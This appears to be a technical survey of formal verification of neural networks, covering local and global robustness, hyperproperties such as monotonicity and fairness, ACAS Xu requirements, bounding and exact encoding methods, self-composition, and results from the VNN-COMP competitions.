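# Verifying global and relational properties of neural networks

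## From checks around one input to claims about the whole network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network can and cannot output. Testing checks only a finite list of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input in a region. Researchers have applied such proofs to networks that classify images, steer aircraft on a taxiway, issue collision warnings and estimate how long a machine part will last. Most of this work concerns very small regions around one known input. A smaller body of work proves broader claims that hold over a whole input domain, relate a network's outputs on several inputs, or relate two networks to each other.

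### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network is a function f that passes a list of numbers x through a sequence of layers to produce another list, f(x). Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function to each result. A very common activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write one such step as Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ holds the values of layer i, Wᵢ its weights and Bᵢ its biases. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, each output is the score of one class, and the highest score normally determines the predicted class. Because weighted sums are linear and the ReLU is linear on each side of zero, f is piecewise linear, meaning that the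 input space divides into regions and f is linear inside each one.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) defines a property as an input set X and an output set Y. A network satisfies the property if every input in X gives an output in Y. An input in X whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a property. It is sound if it never certifies a property that the network violates, and complete if it always ends with a proof or a real counterexample. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown".

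A verifier can give wrong answers even when the algorithm it implements is sound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a yearly contest that awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Some of its benchmarks exist only to catch unsound tools, for example by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches miss. Rounding errors are harder to catch. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point, and the two can disagree on inputs that only just satisfy or violate a property.

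### What a thousand local certificates leave unproved

The most common property is local robustness, which means that the classification does not change within a small distance ε of one fixed input x₀. As a formula, class f(x) = class f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. The bars denote a distance, usually the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes the region a box. Boetius and Leue point out that fixing the input is convenient because the correct class is known in advance, so one run of the network is enough to check a suspected counterexample.

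Researchers repeat this check over a test set and report the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that also pass. One network in Ladner and colleagues classified 83.54% of 10,000 small colour photographs correctly. For 66.04% of the photographs, the classification was correct and was also proved to stay correct when every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Each proof covers only images within that range of one test photograph, and the next photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of these ranges.

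Local certificates cover little of the input domain. If a network has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, a certificate of radius 0.05 covers a box that fills 0.1⁵ of the domain, or one part in 100,000. A thousand such certificates therefore cover at most 1%. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels and a radius of 0.1, a single box fills about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ of the domain. Volume is a harsh measure for images, since most combinations of pixels are noise that no camera would record. It is fairer when the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, because a much larger part of the domain can occur.

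Certifying more inputs would not establish robustness across the whole network. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, observe that there are always inputs arbitrarily close to a decision boundary, and local robustness fails at those inputs. Local robustness therefore cannot hold everywhere, and even a thousand successful checks do not show where it fails.

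### Three ways to ask for more

One way to go beyond checks around one input is to keep the form of the property and enlarge the input set to a whole domain. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose prototype uses 45 small networks. Each network takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible advisories. One requirement is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved two such requirements, each on 42 networks. The proofs cover continuous ranges of distance, angle and speed that are not centred on any recorded flight.

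Another way to go beyond checks around one input is to compare a network's outputs on several inputs. Database systems can use a network to estimate how many rows a query will return, and a larger input should produce a larger estimate. A single estimate cannot violate this requirement, so a violation always consists of two runs. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties.

The remaining way is to run two networks on the same input. An engineer who compresses an image classifier to fit on a phone may want a proof that the small version predicts the same class as the original on every image. Here a counterexample is a single input on which the two networks disagree.

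The size of a property's domain and the number of runs it involves are separate choices. In one aerospace benchmark in the 2026 competition, the network predicts the remaining life of a component. The monotonicity requirement compares inputs but is still local, because it covers only shifts of 5% to 20% from a given data point. Another benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems, has properties that involve a single run but must hold over the entire state space, which has two to six variables. Its proposers say that most existing benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods or part of the space.

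Until recently, the tools' shared input language also limited which properties users could state. Its first version could not express a property that applies the same network more than once. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, can, and it also lets users declare several networks. Two benchmarks available only in that version, monotonic ACAS Xu and isomorphic ACAS Xu, supplied 100 of that year's 3,618 test instances, so relational properties are still a small part of the contest.

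Five relational requirements recur in the literature. In the table, f and g are networks, X is the input domain, and the numbers δ, ε and K are chosen in advance.

| Property | Requirement for all inputs in X | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | If ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ε | Two close inputs with distant outputs |
| Lipschitz continuity | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ | Two inputs between which the output changes too fast |
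| Monotonicity in input i | If xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs are equal, then fⱼ(x) ≤ fⱼ(x′) | An increase in input i that lowers output j |
| Individual fairness | If x and x′ differ only in a sensitive attribute, then class f(x) = class f(x′) | Two otherwise identical people with different decisions |
| Equivalence | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε, or class f(x) = class g(x) | One input on which the networks disagree |

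The first row limits how far the scores may move. Requiring the same class for every close pair would rule out practically any useful classifier, because some close pair always lies on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The second row implies the first, because a network with Lipschitz constant K is globally robust with ε = Kδ. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity omits the condition that the other inputs stay equal. Without that condition, the formula would apply in both directions to any two inputs that agree in coordinate i, so output j would have to depend on input i alone. Athavale and colleagues use a broader version of fairness in which the non-sensitive attributes may also differ slightly. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) studies the strictest form of equivalence, in which two networks compute exactly the same function.

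Group fairness does not fit in this table because it requires rates of decisions or errors to be close between groups of a population, and those rates depend on how often each input occurs. Suppose a network approves a loan whenever an applicant's score exceeds 0.5. In a town where men's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and women's from 0 to 0.8, it approves 50% of the men and 37.5% of the women. In another town, where both groups' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it approves men and women at the same rate. No pair of applicants is a counterexample in either town. A verifier therefore needs a probability distribution over the inputs as well as the network.

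### Bounds, relaxations and exact encodings

Nearly all the proofs rest on a handful of techniques, and a network with two ReLUs is enough to show them. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The property y ≤ 0.6 therefore holds, and with one input a plot would show this. With hundreds of inputs, plotting is impossible, so a verifier has to work from bounds.

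**Interval bounds** give each neuron a smallest and a largest possible value, layer by layer. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The input to h₂ lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on a weighted sum uses each neuron's upper bound where its weight is positive and its lower bound where its weight is negative, which gives y ≤ 1 − 2 · 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines h₁ = 1, which occurs only at x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which occurs only when x is at most 0.5.

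**A linear relaxation** keeps some of that lost connection. If the input z of a ReLU has the same sign over the whole region, the ReLU is stable and exactly linear there. If z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU is unstable, and its graph lies inside the triangle defined by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For h₁ the upper side is (x + 1)/2. The largest y that these inequalities allow is 0.75, at x = 0.5 with h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0. This bound is better than 1 but still above 0.6. The point is not a counterexample, because the real network has h₁ = 0.5 at that input.

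Solving a linear program over all the triangles is slow for large networks. Many verifiers instead keep one lower and one upper line for each neuron and propagate these lines through the layers. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, does this on graphics processors and adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the resulting bounds.

**Exact encodings** allow only the true values. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), each unstable ReLU gets a binary variable b. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives the constraints: z = h − s, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h ≤ M⁺(1 − b) and s ≤ M⁻b, where z always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If b = 0, then s = 0 and h = z, so the ReLU is active; if b = 1, then h = 0. If the input domain is bounded, interval bounds can supply M⁺ and M⁻. If b may also take fractional values and −M⁻ and M⁺ are the exact bounds of z, the constraints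 reduce to the triangle above.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers represent the same choice as a logical formula: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. With n ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. The Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues avoids checking many of them. It lets a ReLU's z and h temporarily violate this condition, repairs them step by step, and splits into two cases only after repeated repairs of the same ReLU. In a trial on two ACAS Xu networks with eight simple queries and a four-hour limit, four general SMT solvers solved at most two queries each, and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any query.

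**Branch and bound** combines cheap bounds with case splits. In the example, the verifier can split on h₁. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x exactly, and the lower sides of the triangle for h₂ give y ≤ 0.5. Both cases satisfy y ≤ 0.6, so the proof needs no split on h₂. If the property were y ≤ 0.4, the search could end with the real counterexample x = 0.5. A verifier can also split the input range, which works best when the network has few inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

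### What exactness costs

In exact verification of ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later found gaps in the proof and repaired them. Their argument also shows that the difficulty lies in finding which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Once those are fixed, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve efficiently. The problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

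In practice this means that no known algorithm is fast on every network, and few computer scientists expect one. Some instances can still be solved quickly. In 2017 Reluplex took an average of about 2.7 hours per network to check one ACAS Xu property on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on four more. The 2026 competition allows 116 seconds for each check on the same networks. Timeouts still occur, however. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 local robustness checks with α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make certification easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 checks ended without an answer, including 14.33% of those on one network.

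Wurm shows that proving local robustness, global robustness in the sense of the table, and exact equivalence are all coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no counterexample exists. Global properties are still harder to verify because they involve more unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative. In a tiny box around one photograph, the inputs to many ReLUs keep the same sign, but over a whole domain far fewer do. A property that compares two runs also contains every ReLU twice, so for a network with n ReLUs the worst case grows from 2ⁿ sign combinations to 2²ⁿ.

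## Input-output requirements over a whole domain

Requirements on single inputs are the easiest to extend from a small region to an operating range, because the verifier still works with one copy of the network and only the input set grows. Researchers have studied this problem on the ACAS Xu networks since 2017 because those networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. They also use the networks to test methods that track the difference between two executions.

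### Two requirements for ACAS Xu

The five inputs are the distance ρ to another aircraft, the intruder, in feet; its direction θ as seen from the own aircraft; its heading ψ relative to the own heading; and the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int, in feet per second. Both angles are in radians. The advisory also depends on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The designers fixed five values for the first and nine for the second, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its outputs score "clear of conflict" and four turns: weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score determines the advisory, unlike in most classifiers, where the highest score does.

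Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks. Requirement 1 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the own aircraft. The score for "clear of conflict" must then stay below a fixed limit:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then y_clear ≤ 1,500.

Requirement 3 rules out "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, so at least one turn must have a lower score:

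if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

Both input sets cover only part of the operating range. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. Requirement 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of that range by volume, and requirement 3 about one part in 40 million. Since ψ runs from −π to π, the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 includes headings slightly to one side of head-on but not their mirror images.

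### Splitting the input box

A verifier can prove such a requirement by cutting the input box into pieces. It starts with a list that holds the whole box and repeats these steps until the list is empty:

1. Take a box from the list and compute bounds on the outputs over it.
2. If the bounds prove the requirement on this box, discard the box.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a few points in the box. If one of them violates the requirement, stop and report a counterexample.
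4. If none does, cut the box in half along one input and return both halves to the list.

For the two-ReLU network y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), interval bounds over the whole range from −1 to 1 are too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6. Repeatedly halving the unproved intervals produces cuts at 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The same method then gives y ≤ 0.5625 on each of the six intervals, which completes the proof. The two narrowest intervals lie just to the right of x = 0.5, where the output comes closest to the limit.

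Splitting also helps with requirement 3. A network may score a left turn best when the intruder is slightly to the right and a right turn best when it is slightly to the left, so no single turn scores better than "clear of conflict" over the whole box. On each small piece, one turn may do so, and the verifier then needs only that one comparison.

The error of interval bounds shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the box, so if a requirement holds with some margin everywhere, splitting eventually proves it. If the output exactly reaches a limit that it must stay strictly below, the procedure can keep splitting forever around the point where this happens.

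The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With five inputs, cutting each side into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer bounding 10,000 boxes per second would finish in ten seconds. For a 28 by 28 grey image, cutting each side just once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Cutting the ranges of only a few pixels does little to tighten the bound. If all inputs contribute equally to its looseness, halving the range of one pixel removes about 0.06% of the looseness, compared with 10% for one of five inputs.

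Tools therefore choose what to split according to the problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a verifier that splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones. CORA, another entrant, splits both at once and repeatedly narrows the region that could still contain violations. In 2025 the developers of α,β-CROWN added a step that removes the parts of a box where no counterexample can lie. They report that this reduced total running time by more than half on some control problems.

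Results on ACAS Xu show how much such case analysis contributes. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 requirements that the best tools proved. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested requirements 3 and 4 on 20 instances each. Interval bounds, which are cruder, proved none without splitting. They also tested star sets, which describe a region by a centre, a list of directions and linear constraints on how far to move along each. Star sets with relaxed ReLUs proved 10 instances of requirement 3 and 9 of requirement 4, in less than a second on average. An exact version proved 8 and 9, and reached the 900-second time limit on most of the others.

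Another approach checks the network one linear piece at a time instead of cutting the domain into boxes. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) check the requirement on one piece, then use linear programs to find the neighbouring pieces across each boundary, and continue until they have covered every piece in a bounded region. The amount of computation depends on how many neuron boundaries cross the region. One network with two inputs and a single layer of 20 ReLUs had 91 pieces. With five inputs, a single layer of 20 ReLUs can create up to 21,700 pieces, and a layer of 300 can create up to about 20 billion.

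### Which inputs belong in the domain

For images, more computing power would not solve the whole problem, because most combinations of pixels look like random noise. A digit classifier assigns one of ten digits to such an image, although none is correct. A failure on noise may therefore have no bearing on how the classifier behaves in use. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) points out a related weakness of local robustness, which defines the correct answer only for the labelled image at the centre of each region. A whole-domain requirement must specify the set of relevant inputs and the correct answer, or range of acceptable answers, for each one.

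When the inputs are measurements, physical limits are often enough to define the domain. This is the case for ACAS Xu and for the benchmark on the remaining life of an aircraft component, whose networks take 400 to 800 inputs from sensor readings over successive time steps. Some of the benchmark's checks require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. Others test local robustness and monotonicity. Seven tools solved all 62 checks in 2026.

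A box of separate limits can still contain impossible inputs, such as a temperature that jumps from its minimum to its maximum between two readings. A user can exclude such jumps with linear constraints on successive readings. Linear and mixed-integer programs accept these constraints, as does version 2.0 of the competition's input language. Other constraints are harder to write down. One power-grid benchmark varies the demand for electricity across the grid, but according to its proposal, these variations do not exactly match physical laws.

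If the input limits used in such a proof are too wide, the verifier may report a counterexample that cannot occur, and if they are too narrow, the proof does not cover some inputs that the system will receive.

### Realistic inputs from a generator

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) uses a generative model to define the set of realistic images, because no simple list of limits separates handwritten digits from static. The model is a network G that turns a short list of random numbers z, called noise, into an image. Feeding G's output into a classifier C gives one larger network, C(G(z)), whose inputs are the noise values. Each class c has its own generator G_c, so the intended class of every generated image is known.

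Under a probabilistic definition of global correctness, a classifier C is δ-correct if, for every class c, it assigns the label c to an input G_c(z), generated for that class from random noise z, with probability at least 1 − δ. Global robustness also requires the label to remain c for all noise within a distance ε of z, again with probability at least 1 − δ. Random sampling gives an estimate of the first probability, with a precision of about one percentage point for 10,000 samples. Because this is a statistical estimate, rare failures can remain.

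In the experiments, three digit classifiers of different sizes all scored about 99.8% on the usual test images. On images from a generator whose training data included rotated, sheared and shifted digits, they scored between 92.8% and 93.8%. Training the classifiers on such images as well raised the lower scores to between 95.2% and 97.7%.

Estimating global robustness was too slow for comparing many classifiers, because each sample requires a local robustness proof. Fijalkow and Gupta say one proof on a medium-sized network takes between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At one minute each, 10,000 proofs would take a week. They therefore searched for violations instead, by moving the noise in small steps towards a wrong answer, and found some in less than a minute.

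Both notions depend on the quality of the generator. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96 of them. The other four were unrecognisable or misidentified, so a classifier that fails on such images may not be at fault. To test the dependence on training data, they trained two generators on separate sets of about 17,000 images per digit, and the two gave nearly the same results for every classifier. This suggests that chance differences between training sets matter little, but it is weaker evidence about handwriting styles missing from both sets, because neither generator would be likely to produce them.

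If the noise has few dimensions, a verifier can avoid sampling by treating the joined network like any other and proving a requirement for every noise value in a box. One benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for a network that steers an aircraft on a taxiway from camera images. The joined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two noise values between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce from that box. It does not establish how closely the generator imitates the real camera, so it may not cover the images that the camera records.

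### Tiling the states of the world

Yang and Rinard replace the learned generator with an explicit model of the world and the sensor. Their specification consists of a set of world states, a function giving the inputs the sensor can record in each state, and a function giving the correct output for each state. In their example, a camera points along a straight road, and a network estimates the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from a 32-by-32-pixel image. The state consists of these two numbers, with the offset ranging from −40 to 40 units of roughly 5 centimetres and the angle from −60° to 60°.

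Their algorithm, Tiler, divides the state space into small tiles. For each tile, it computes

- the range [l, u] of correct answers, which in this example is simply the range of offsets or angles in the tile;
- a box of images that contains everything the camera can record from the tile;
- the range [l′, u′] of the network's outputs over that box, by mixed-integer programming;
- the error bound max(u′ − l, u − l′).

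Tiler finds the box of images by following each pixel's line of sight as the camera moves within the tile and recording the darkest and brightest points it meets on the road. Suppose a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's estimates lie between 9.6 and 10.8. The error bound is then 0.8, the larger of 10.8 − 10.0 and 10.1 − 9.6. The largest bound over all tiles holds for every image the modelled camera can take.

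With tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, the example needed 960,000 tiles and four optimisation problems for each. Solving them took about 15 hours on 40 processors. The proof bounded the error at 12.66 units (roughly 63 centimetres) for the offset and 7.13° for the angle. On 99% of the state space, the proved bound on the offset error was below 2.65 units. Yang and Rinard also ran the network on sampled positions and found an offset error of 9.12 units, so the true worst-case offset error lies between 9.12 and 12.66 units.

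Part of this gap comes from the tiles. Even a perfect network would receive an error bound as large as the tile's width, and each box contains images that the camera cannot take. Smaller tiles reduce both effects but create more verification problems to solve. Larger tiles do not always save time, because they make more ReLUs unstable. In the experiment, the total time rose again once the tile width exceeded 0.2.

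The method avoids having to check 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes because it splits two state variables instead of the pixels. The number of tiles still grows quickly with the number of state variables. Adding the camera's height as a third variable, split into 100 steps, would produce 96 million tiles, which would take about two months to check at the same speed.

The guarantee depends on the camera model, whose scene contains a road, three painted lines and a dark sky, with no shadows, rain or other vehicles. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether an arbitrary image could come from this scene, but it is easy to check whether the image lies in one of the boxes. An image outside all of them cannot come from the modelled scene, so a system could reject it while running. An image inside a box gets an output within the range already computed for that tile, but may still be one the modelled camera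 could not take.

### Whole-domain proofs in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 competition included several benchmarks with few inputs and broad or generator-based input sets. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on three of them, as reported by Ladner and colleagues. No other tool correctly solved more instances on any of the three.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters per network | Input set | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
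|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | Defined parts of the operating range | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | The entire bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance estimate | 5 | 500,000–68 million | Small ranges of distance and noise | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The time limit per check averaged 116 seconds for ACAS Xu, roughly 90 seconds for the safety certificates and 17 minutes for the image generator. Two other tools, PyRAT and Vibecheck, also solved every ACAS Xu instance. Vibecheck's developers had AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write it over two months.

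The safety certificates come closest to a proof over a whole domain. Each certificate is a network that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier must show that every marked state satisfies the safety constraints and that the controlled system never leaves the marked set. The benchmark network includes the controller and the system's dynamics, so these proofs also depend on a model, here of how the system moves. The simple tool that does no splitting found all six counterexamples but proved none of the six valid certificates.

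The image-generator benchmark has much larger networks, but α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances, so verifying a large network can be feasible when it has few inputs. But each check covers only a small range of distances and noise values, so the results do not show that a network could be verified over its whole input range.

Realistic camera scenes remain much harder to cover. Another 2026 benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of indoor rooms and, like Tiler, converts camera movements into a range for each pixel. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and take 5,376 pixel values as input. The checks cover only tiny movements around one camera position, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Yang and Rinard covered about four metres and 120 degrees in 2019, but with a much smaller network and a road they drew themselves.

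## Joining copies of a network so that ordinary verifiers can be used

Methods such as input splitting work on one network with one input at a time. Monotonicity, global robustness and individual fairness relate two or more runs of a network, so a verifier built for single runs cannot check them directly. A common solution is to join copies of the network into one larger network, which takes a pair of inputs to the original as a single input.

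### Properties of several executions

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty in 2008 for requirements that relate several executions. For example, a program must not leak a password through its public output, so two executions that differ only in the password must produce the same output. Checking this requires comparing executions, since a single one cannot reveal a violation. Such a requirement is called a 2-safety property because two executions are enough to show any violation.

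In a feed-forward network, the input determines the whole execution. As Athavale and colleagues note, a claim about all pairs of executions is therefore a claim about all pairs of inputs. Boetius and Leue use this in their formal definition. A hyperproperty over v inputs consists of

- a set X of admissible input tuples (x¹, …, xᵛ), and
- a set Y of allowed tuples (x¹, …, xᵛ, y¹, …, yᵛ), which contain inputs and outputs together.

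A network f satisfies the hyperproperty if (x¹, …, xᵛ, f(x¹), …, f(xᵛ)) lies in Y for every tuple (x¹, …, xᵛ) in X. Monotonicity, global robustness and Lipschitz continuity need v = 2. For individual fairness, Boetius and Leue set v to the number of values the sensitive attribute can take, and require f to assign the same class to all v inputs.

### One network made of two copies

Self-composition duplicates every neuron and connection of f to form a network F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′)), whose two halves have the same weights and no connections between them. For the two-ReLU example y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), the joined network has two inputs, four ReLUs and two outputs. To express global robustness, a user adds the input condition |x − x′| ≤ 0.1 and the output condition |y − y′| ≤ 0.1. The property holds because the slope of y is always 0, 1 or −1.

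MILP and SMT solvers accept such conditions directly, but many verifiers that work with bounds expect a box, in which each input has its own fixed limits. No single box describes the pairs that are at most 0.1 apart, because they form a diagonal band across the square of all pairs.

### Generating the inputs and checking the outputs

Boetius and Leue place one small network before the copies and another after them. They set the weights of both by hand, so these networks represent the conditions exactly and involve no training. The construction has four steps:

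1. Choose a box W of free parameters w.
2. Build a generator network that turns each w into an input tuple, so that its outputs are exactly the tuples in X.
3. Feed each input of the tuple into its own copy of f.
4. Build a checker network that receives all inputs and outputs and returns one number, which is non-negative exactly when the tuple lies in Y.

The joined network computes

F(w) = check(x¹, …, xᵛ, f(x¹), …, f(xᵛ)), where (x¹, …, xᵛ) = generate(w).

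The hyperproperty holds exactly when F(w) ≥ 0 for every w in W, which is an ordinary requirement on a single network. The verifier must support connections that skip layers, because the generated inputs may also go straight to the checker.

For global robustness, the generator takes an input x and a shift τ whose coordinates lie between −δ and δ. It returns x and a second input x′, which is x + τ with any coordinate outside the domain moved to the nearest limit. This never moves the two inputs further apart, because x lies within the domain. The checker returns ε − maxⱼ |fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′)|.

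A checker can represent any combination of "and" and "or" over comparisons. The comparison a ≥ b becomes the number a − b, "and" becomes a minimum and "or" becomes a maximum. With two classes, the condition that both inputs receive the same class is

max( min(y₁ − y₂, y′₁ − y′₂), min(y₂ − y₁, y′₂ − y′₁) ) ≥ 0.

If the scores are (3, 1) for one input and (2, 5) for the other, the two minima are −3 and −2. The checker returns −2 and so reports a violation. An input with two equal top scores counts as belonging to both classes.

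### Monotonicity step by step

Suppose output j must not fall when input i rises and the other inputs stay the same. The parameters are two values, a and b, for input i and one shared list c of values for the other inputs. For a network with n inputs, the box W therefore has n + 1 dimensions.

The values a and b can come in either order, so the generator has to sort them. A single ReLU is enough. With r = ReLU(a − b),

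min(a, b) = a − r and max(a, b) = b + r.

If a is larger than the other value, r equals the difference between them and the formulas swap the two. Otherwise r is 0 and both stay in place. The generator returns x, which combines c with the smaller value, and x′, which combines c with the larger one. The checker returns fⱼ(x′) − fⱼ(x), which is negative exactly when the output falls.

Boetius and Leue work through the decreasing case, which reverses the sign of the checker. Their generator also draws the other inputs separately for each copy, which makes the condition in their formula too strict. The shared list c removes this problem.

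The two-ReLU example has no other inputs, so W is the square in which a and b run from −1 to 1. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, then r = 0.5, and the generator returns x = 0.4 and x′ = 0.9. The outputs are 0.4 and 0.1, so F(w) = −0.3, and the pair is a counterexample. If the domain ends at 0.5, the output equals ReLU(x) and the property holds.

Even then, the margin is zero wherever a = b, because both copies receive the same input. Splitting only the input box may therefore never finish. Splitting on the ReLUs does finish, because there are finitely many cases. With no margin, rounding can also make two nearly equal inputs look like a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, a tool got full points for a counterexample whose outputs met the stated condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but the organisers did not use such a counterexample to overturn another tool's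 proof.

### When the allowed output gap depends on the inputs

For monotonicity, the checker needs only the outputs. A Lipschitz condition also needs the inputs, because the permitted output gap grows with the distance between them. Here the generator passes on any two inputs from the domain unchanged, and the checker returns

K · ‖x − x′‖ − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

Let K = 0.9 in the two-ReLU example. The inputs 0.5 and 0.9 give outputs 0.5 and 0.1, so the checker returns 0.9 · 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.04, which is a violation. The inputs −0.5 and 0.4 give outputs 0 and 0.4. The output gap is again 0.4, but the inputs are 0.9 apart, so the checker returns 0.9 · 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.41 and the pair passes. The size of the output gap is therefore not enough to distinguish the two pairs.

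### What duplication costs

An exact solver loses no precision on the joined network, but it may have to search much longer. If f has 50 unstable ReLUs over the domain, two copies have 100, and the worst-case number of sign combinations rises from 2⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need 13 days for the first and about 40 trillion years for the second. Real solvers rule out most combinations early, so these figures are upper limits. Solvers that rely on approximate bounds also lose precision, because bounding the copies separately discards the connection between them.

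The generator and checker also add ReLUs. Monotonicity requires only one, but keeping a shifted image inside its pixel range takes two per pixel. A 28 by 28 image therefore needs 1,568, which is more than many small networks contain.

For input splitting, the number of free parameters matters more than the number of ReLUs. On ACAS Xu, dividing each parameter's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes for a requirement on single runs, which has five parameters. A monotonicity check has six parameters and a million boxes, and a Lipschitz check has ten parameters and ten billion boxes. A verifier that covers 100,000 boxes in ten seconds would take more than 11 days on the Lipschitz check.

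A verifier can also check fairness with different numbers of copies. If the sensitive attribute has five values, it can join five copies in one query or compare the values two at a time in ten queries. With 50 unstable ReLUs per copy, the worst case is 2²⁵⁰ combinations for the single query and a total of 10 · 2¹⁰⁰ for the ten queries.

Boetius and Leue did not test their construction in experiments. They report that the verifiers of 2017 could not handle global robustness, but that specialised methods have since proved global robustness and fairness. One explanation they offer is that trained networks seem to use far fewer sign combinations than they could. The construction can serve as a baseline for comparison and check properties that have no specialised tool, but they do not expect it to replace specialised methods.

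### Turning one verification question into another

Joined networks also explain why many verification questions belong to the same complexity class. Wurm gives a series of conversions that each turn one question into another by adding a few neurons. The table shows three of these conversions, where x₀ is a fixed input.

| Original question | Outputs of the joined network | Equivalent question |
|---|---|---|
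| Do the outputs of f stay within ε of f(x₀) near x₀? | All differences fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x₀) and fⱼ(x₀) − fⱼ(x), and the constant ε | Is the constant ε the highest score for every x near x₀? |
| Do f and g compute the same function? | All differences fⱼ(x) − gⱼ(x) and gⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x), and the constant 0 | Is the constant 0 the highest score for every x? |
| Is f globally robust? | The amount by which each difference between fⱼ(x) and fⱼ(x′), in either direction, exceeds ε | Does the joined network compute the same function as one that always returns 0? |

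The first two rows lead to a standard classification check, with the added constant treated as the correct class. A network with ten outputs becomes a classifier with 21 scores.

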